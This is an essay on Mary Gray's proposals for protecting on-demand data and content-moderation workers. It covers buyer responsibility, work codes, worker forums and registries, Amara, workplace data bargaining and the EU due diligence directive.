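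The paradox could still hold after these changes, because it is a prediction that new tasks will replace the old ones. But it doesn't cover how many people the new tasks will need, or whether Joan could do them. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off about 500 data annotators, mostly generalists, while planning a tenfold increase in its specialist tutors. A doctor who corrects a model's medical answers is also doing last-mile work, but someone without a medical degree couldn't get that job.

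In content moderation, TikTok put hundreds of jobs in Britain at risk in August 2025 as it expanded its use of AI, although it also planned to move some of the work to people elsewhere. Both cases suggest that companies still want human judgment, but perhaps from different people.

WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* and eTrade for all's *The Artificial Intelligence illusion* both describe a large hidden workforce that AI companies still depend on. This is evidence that the work still exists, but it doesn't show whether demand is rising or falling. Gray said in 2019 that nobody had an effective way to count these workers, which makes both growth and decline hard to measure.

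If demand for ordinary task work falls, pro-rated and voluntary accounts will fail the people who most need them, since contributions shrink along with earnings. A charge on tasks would also raise less money. Universal health care, public education and co-working space would still work, though fewer people might need a desk for on-demand tasks. Corporate taxes could bring in more if companies replaced workers with software and made larger profits.

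Companies have little reason to pay for the availability of people they no longer expect to call. The retainer would still help people pay their bills, but Gray would have to defend it as relief for people who have lost their work to machines, which is the argument for a basic income that she criticized in 2019.

Workers who helped train those machines might also claim a share of the profits for their past work. Gray comes closer to this idea in her Aspen Institute essay, where she calls data about people's work their "most valuable bargaining chip". The data gives them bargaining power only while companies want more of it, so workers like Joan would have to bargain before the tasks ran out.

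## What the firms that buy the labor should owe

Companies put employees on the payroll, but they often buy on-demand work through their procurement offices. Gray said in her 2019 talk that they then account for the workers much as they do for paper. A company may also buy the labor through a vendor, a separate firm that serves as the "employer of record". The vendor signs the workers' contracts and takes on whatever legal duties an employer has, so the buyer can have full-time labor available on demand without owing the workers anything directly.

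Gray said every large technology company has an internal platform of this kind, hidden from outsiders and larger than Mechanical Turk. She gave no figures, and the accounting she describes would make the claim hard to check.

Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, explain that when several firms stand between a labeler and the final client, each can treat working conditions as another's responsibility. It is also hard for labelers to complain to a client they can't identify. Kenyan labelers on a website called Remotasks, for example, didn't know that it belonged to Scale AI, which supplies data to the big technology companies.

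### Payment, disclosure and rules for vendors

Gray wants the law to make buyers responsible again. In her 2015 essay, she accepts that platforms need ways to stop people from scamming them, but asks for "equal vigilance" toward employers who misclassify workers, pay them late or don't pay them at all.

New York City's Freelance Isn't Free Act, in force since 2017, requires clients to pay freelancers by the agreed date, or within 30 days if the contract doesn't give one. A freelancer who sues over non-payment can win double the amount owed. But the law applies only when a freelancer's work for one client comes to at least $800 over 120 days. Someone like Joan, who works for many requesters, would rarely reach that with any of them.

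A law for task work would need a much lower threshold. It would also have to deal with rejections, because banning non-payment would achieve little if requesters could still reject work without giving a reason that someone else could review. The platform is the obvious company to hold responsible, because it handles every payment and a regulator could fine it once for thousands of small losses.

Gray also wants platforms to disclose when they sell the top places in their search results. Otherwise a client may think the first worker on the list did the best work, when that place went to the highest bidder. This rule would matter on freelance websites such as Upwork, where clients look through profiles, but would do little on Mechanical Turk, where workers pick the tasks.

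Her broadest proposal is the good work code, a set of minimum conditions that firms would require of every platform or vendor that supplies them with labor. The one example she gave in the talk was that regulation should require a company that hires a vendor to make sure the vendor provides health care. She didn't say what else the code should contain, but others have drafted such lists. The National Domestic Workers Alliance, an American labor group, published its own Good Work Code in 2015, whose eight values include safety, transparency and a livable wage. Fairwork, a research project at Oxford, scores platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Du and Okolo report that Fairwork surveyed more than 700 workers on 15 platforms and found that none of the platforms did better than the "bare minimum".

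Large buyers can impose conditions on their suppliers. In 2015 Microsoft began requiring its larger American suppliers to give 15 days of paid leave a year to employees who did substantial work for it. No law required this, which counts a little against Gray's view that these changes need regulation. But the policy covered only the regular staff of American suppliers. A woman in Hyderabad who spends ten minutes on a Microsoft task is not on any supplier's staff, so a health care rule written the same way would not cover her either.

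### The comparison with clothing factories

Gray gave her talk on the day of a strike by Uber and Lyft drivers. She asked the audience to think about on-demand services as carefully as some of them think about clothes and food. She said consumer campaigns and boycotts had led to the Bangladesh Accord and begun to make companies accountable for the long supply chain behind a shirt.

Clothing brands and unions signed the Accord in 2013, weeks after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed near Dhaka and killed more than 1,130 people. It sent independent engineers into the factories and published what they found. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. Public anger helped persuade the brands to sign, but the agreement worked because unions could enforce it. This fits Gray's conclusion that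 consumer pressure "will never be enough" and that workers can't depend on businesses being kind.

Consumers have even less power over ghost work than over clothing. A passenger doesn't know that someone checked the driver's photograph and has nothing like a shirt label to read. Most requesters are also businesses or researchers rather than consumers. A requester can change a setting and recruit workers elsewhere the same afternoon, while a clothing brand needs months to move its orders to factories in another country.

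On-demand work would be easier to inspect than factory work in one respect, because a platform records every task, payment and rejection, so an auditor wouldn't have to rely on a manager's timesheets. The main gap in those records would be the unpaid time workers spend looking for tasks.

Joan Kinyua, founding president of the Data Labelers Association in Kenya, told the AI Now Institute that "naming and shaming" has worked where laws haven't, because companies such as Meta don't want bad press. She didn't give an example of a company that changed its practices as a result, so it's hard to tell how much the tactic does beyond embarrassing companies.

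### Forums, portable records and unions

Some of Gray's proposals for platforms are cheap, such as setting up online forums and in-person meetings and rewarding experienced workers for teaching new ones. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Suri and colleagues found that workers already help each other with paperwork, point each other to good requesters and keep each other company, which they do because the platforms don't provide this support.

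Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, tried to measure how common this contact is. In August and September 2015 they posted a task on Mechanical Turk that paid $1 and took about ten minutes. Each worker chose a nickname, answered questions about themselves and swapped nicknames with any other workers they knew. They could then enter those nicknames on a network map, which drew a line between each pair. The researchers paid nothing extra for each link, so that workers had no financial reason to invent friends.

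In all, 10,354 people took part, which the researchers consider close to a census of active workers at the time. Only 1,389 of them, or 13.4 percent, had a link to anyone else. They reported 5,268 links between them, and nearly 90 percent of the links involved contact through a forum. The connected workers looked more successful:

| | Connected workers | Unconnected workers |
|---|---|---|
| Active for more than a year | 54.9% | 45.9% |
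| Use at least one forum | 83.0% | 55.5% |
| Have "Masters" status, Amazon's mark of a good worker | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| Average approval rate | 98.6% | 97.4% |

The gap in approval rates is small, but even one percentage point can open up many more tasks. Connected workers also tended to find the researchers' task sooner.

Yin and colleagues say these are only correlations. Contact may help people get their work approved, but people who are good at the work may also stay longer and meet more colleagues. The study didn't measure earnings, and it probably understates contact, since more than half of the "unconnected" workers used a forum and could have learned from it without exchanging nicknames with anyone.

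Even if contact with other workers raises one worker's income, it might not raise everyone's. The researchers suggest that connected workers could use up the best-paid tasks before isolated workers hear of them. In that case, a forum open to all workers would spread the good tasks more evenly but wouldn't create more of them. It could still save workers time and let them warn each other about requesters who don't pay.

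Requesters may have mixed feelings about workers collaborating. Gray expects collaboration to produce better work, and for transcription or translation it probably does. But checking answers by majority works only if people answer separately, and a psychologist running an experiment doesn't want the participants to discuss it beforehand.

The type of contact matters too. About 88 percent of the workers in the study lived in the United States, and connected Americans mostly talked on forums. Workers elsewhere were slightly more likely to have a connection, but they had about half as many connections on average and mostly talked one-on-one, by message or in person. Nearly 78 percent of the connected workers outside the United States belonged to small groups cut off from the main network. Gray's in-person meetings might therefore help workers in India more than another English-language forum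 would.

She also proposes a registry, run by neither the platforms nor the requesters, where workers could build a record of their jobs and ratings. Someone with 20,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk has to start over on the next website, which makes it harder to leave. Riyaz Khan would have kept an independent record when Amazon closed his account.

But a registry would carry bad ratings as well as good ones. If it copied approval rates unchanged, a careless requester's rejection could count against a worker on every other platform. Workers would need a way to correct the record, and whoever ran the registry would have to decide what to do about Indian workers who share one account and therefore one reputation.

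According to Bodie's review for Jotwell, *Ghost Work* proposes that unions or similar bodies match workers with jobs and settle grievances, especially about pay. It makes little sense for one worker to spend an hour disputing a rejected five-cent task, but a union could take up a thousand such complaints about the same requester together. As a hiring hall, it could also vouch for its members, which would reduce the need for a separate registry.

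American law makes collective bargaining difficult for contractors. The antitrust exemption that lets unions bargain over wages mainly protects employees, so contractors who agree on a minimum price risk a price-fixing case. Workers who organize may also lose their jobs. Du and Okolo mention content moderators in Turkey who say a TikTok contractor fired them for trying to unionize. The new ILO convention would help in countries that ratify it. Philippine Times' *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), a reprint of a Human Rights Watch statement, lists collective bargaining among the rights the convention gives platform workers whatever their legal status.

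### Amara as a fairer platform

Gray's favorite example of a better platform is Amara, the captioning and translation site. It began with volunteers who wanted to make videos accessible to deaf people and speakers of other languages. Companies saw the results and offered to pay for faster work, so the nonprofit behind Amara created a paid service, Amara On Demand. Gray thinks it treats people better because it grew out of a community that was already attentive to its members. Translators often work alone, but Amara built tools that let them work together. Gray and Suri's book describes Karen, a 37-year-old mother who wrote captions for $15 an hour, about twice the federal minimum wage.

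At the 2019 talk, the moderator, Sareeta Amrute, put the usual objection to Dean Jansen, who ran the nonprofit. Amara has a "double bottom line", meaning that it tries to treat workers fairly as well as cover its costs, and critics call this a nice idea that can't survive in business. Jansen asked in reply what "sustainable" means, and for whom. He said that the established translation companies had very high margins when Amara arrived, and that some of the companies at the cheap end of the market are among the most profitable in history. Amrute gave Mechanical Turk as an example.

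This is a good answer about what Amazon could afford, but a less complete one about Amara, which doesn't have Amazon's money and has to win customers who can go elsewhere. Its competitors' high margins left it room to pay more and still offer a reasonable price, and by 2019 it had grown from around 200 translators to thousands, with a staff of about 30. But its competitors now include AI models that caption and translate for almost nothing, and no pay policy can bring the price of a human translator down that far. Amara is mainly evidence that a platform can treat workers decently while customers still need them.

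### Bargaining over workplace data

In her Aspen Institute essay, Gray moves from people paid to produce data to people who produce it by doing their jobs. Office software can record how employees write, schedule and talk to each other, and companies can use those records to build AI tools. Gray compares this with the work of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch to remove wasted motion. Taylor studied one person's movements at a time, while the new tools combine everyone's interactions, and managers may use the results to decide whose work to cut.

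Gray wants workers to have the right to bargain collectively over this data and to help decide what the tools are for. She would also make it illegal for employers to track people outside the workplace. One of her models is the European works council, a body of elected employees that management must consult on certain decisions. She writes that Microsoft, then her employer, routinely works with such councils, but she wants workers involved long before a tool nears release.

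Her other model is a group of community health organizations in California that are working with her research team on data trusts. In these trusts, the community controls its own records and decides who may learn from them, and clients can check what happens to their data and withdraw their consent. The example shows how people might govern data together, but these organizations are protecting their clients' health information, often from outside institutions. Employees would be bargaining with a boss who already holds the data and pays their wages.

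The Aspen essay widens Gray's earlier proposals considerably. In 2019 an audience member asked her about the online tests that make people identify pictures to prove they aren't robots. She called such unpaid work a "robbery of our time" but said that she and Suri had chosen to write about paid labor. The essay extends an employer's duties to cover the value it gets from data that nobody was separately paid to make.

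It is less clear how a works council would serve on-demand workers, because it represents the employees of one company, whereas a labeler may have forty clients and never meet another person who works for them. The idea is also in some tension with the portable registry. A detailed work history helps someone find the next job, but a bad manager could also use it against them. The two ideas are compatible only if workers control who sees the record and what it includes.

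### Workers in other countries

Mark Graham, who directs Fairwork, thinks the countries where data workers live have little power to protect them. In a 2025 *Q&A* with Context, he said that a politician in the Philippines who improves conditions may drive the jobs away, and "the only thing worse than bad jobs is no jobs." Jobs can also leave when workers unionize. Like Gray, he would instead regulate the companies that buy the work, because they can move tasks more easily than they can give up their European customers.

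Kenya shows how hard it can be to hold the firms that buy the labor legally responsible. Kinyua says that Meta, in an ongoing case, argued that Kenyans couldn't sue it there because it isn't registered in the country. Du and Okolo report that a Kenyan court did allow a case over mass layoffs of content moderators to proceed. But on Kinyua's reading, a 2024 law protects big technology companies from such suits and leaves workers able to sue only the outsourcing firm.

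Graham called the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive the "last best hope" for these workers. The directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains and to act on what they find. It is the closest existing law to Gray's idea of making buyers responsible for their vendors. It may avoid the argument about who counts as an employee, because the rights it lists include an adequate living income for the self-employed.

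The EU has since weakened the directive. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, a revision took effect on March 18, 2026. The law firm Eubelius says the directive originally applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The thresholds are now 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Member states have until July 26, 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies don't have to comply until July 26, 2029.

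The directive covers companies from outside the EU if they have more than €1.5 billion in turnover there. That should still include Amazon and Microsoft, which matter most for the platforms Gray studied. A smaller AI company could buy millions of labels from Nairobi without being covered.

Rühl's *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (2026) explains that the revision also no longer requires member states to let victims sue companies for breaking the due diligence rules. Member states can still allow such suits, and Rühl urges them to. Where they don't, a labeler would depend mainly on a national regulator to act for her.

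More cuts are possible. In the Turnberry trade deal, the EU promised the United States that the directive wouldn't unduly restrict transatlantic trade (García Esteban, *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*, 2026). Abdulla reported in August that Washington was pressing for a narrower law (*US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms*, 2026). A November letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the directive a threat to the American economy and to "United States sovereignty" (*Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD*, 2026).

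García Esteban recommends a different tool, from the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. If a factory denies its workers the right to organize, the importing country can suspend that factory's lower tariffs. This puts pressure on one workplace without punishing a whole country. It would be hard to use for data work, though, because countries generally don't charge tariffs on a file of labeled pictures, so there is no lower tariff to suspend.

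Kinyua wants fairly modest changes for data workers: normal hours, better pay, holidays, money for hospital bills, and an end to arbitrary account closures. Some of the people she represents already receive a monthly salary, so workers can have an employer and still lack most of these things. That supports Gray's focus on the company at the top of the chain.

Kinyua, however, would first end the invisibility between workers and clients. She wants to know who she is working for and what she is helping to build. Gray's disclosure rule is about paid search placements, so it wouldn't give her this information. Requiring vendors to name the client would cost very little, and workers who knew the name could take their complaints to the company paying for the work.
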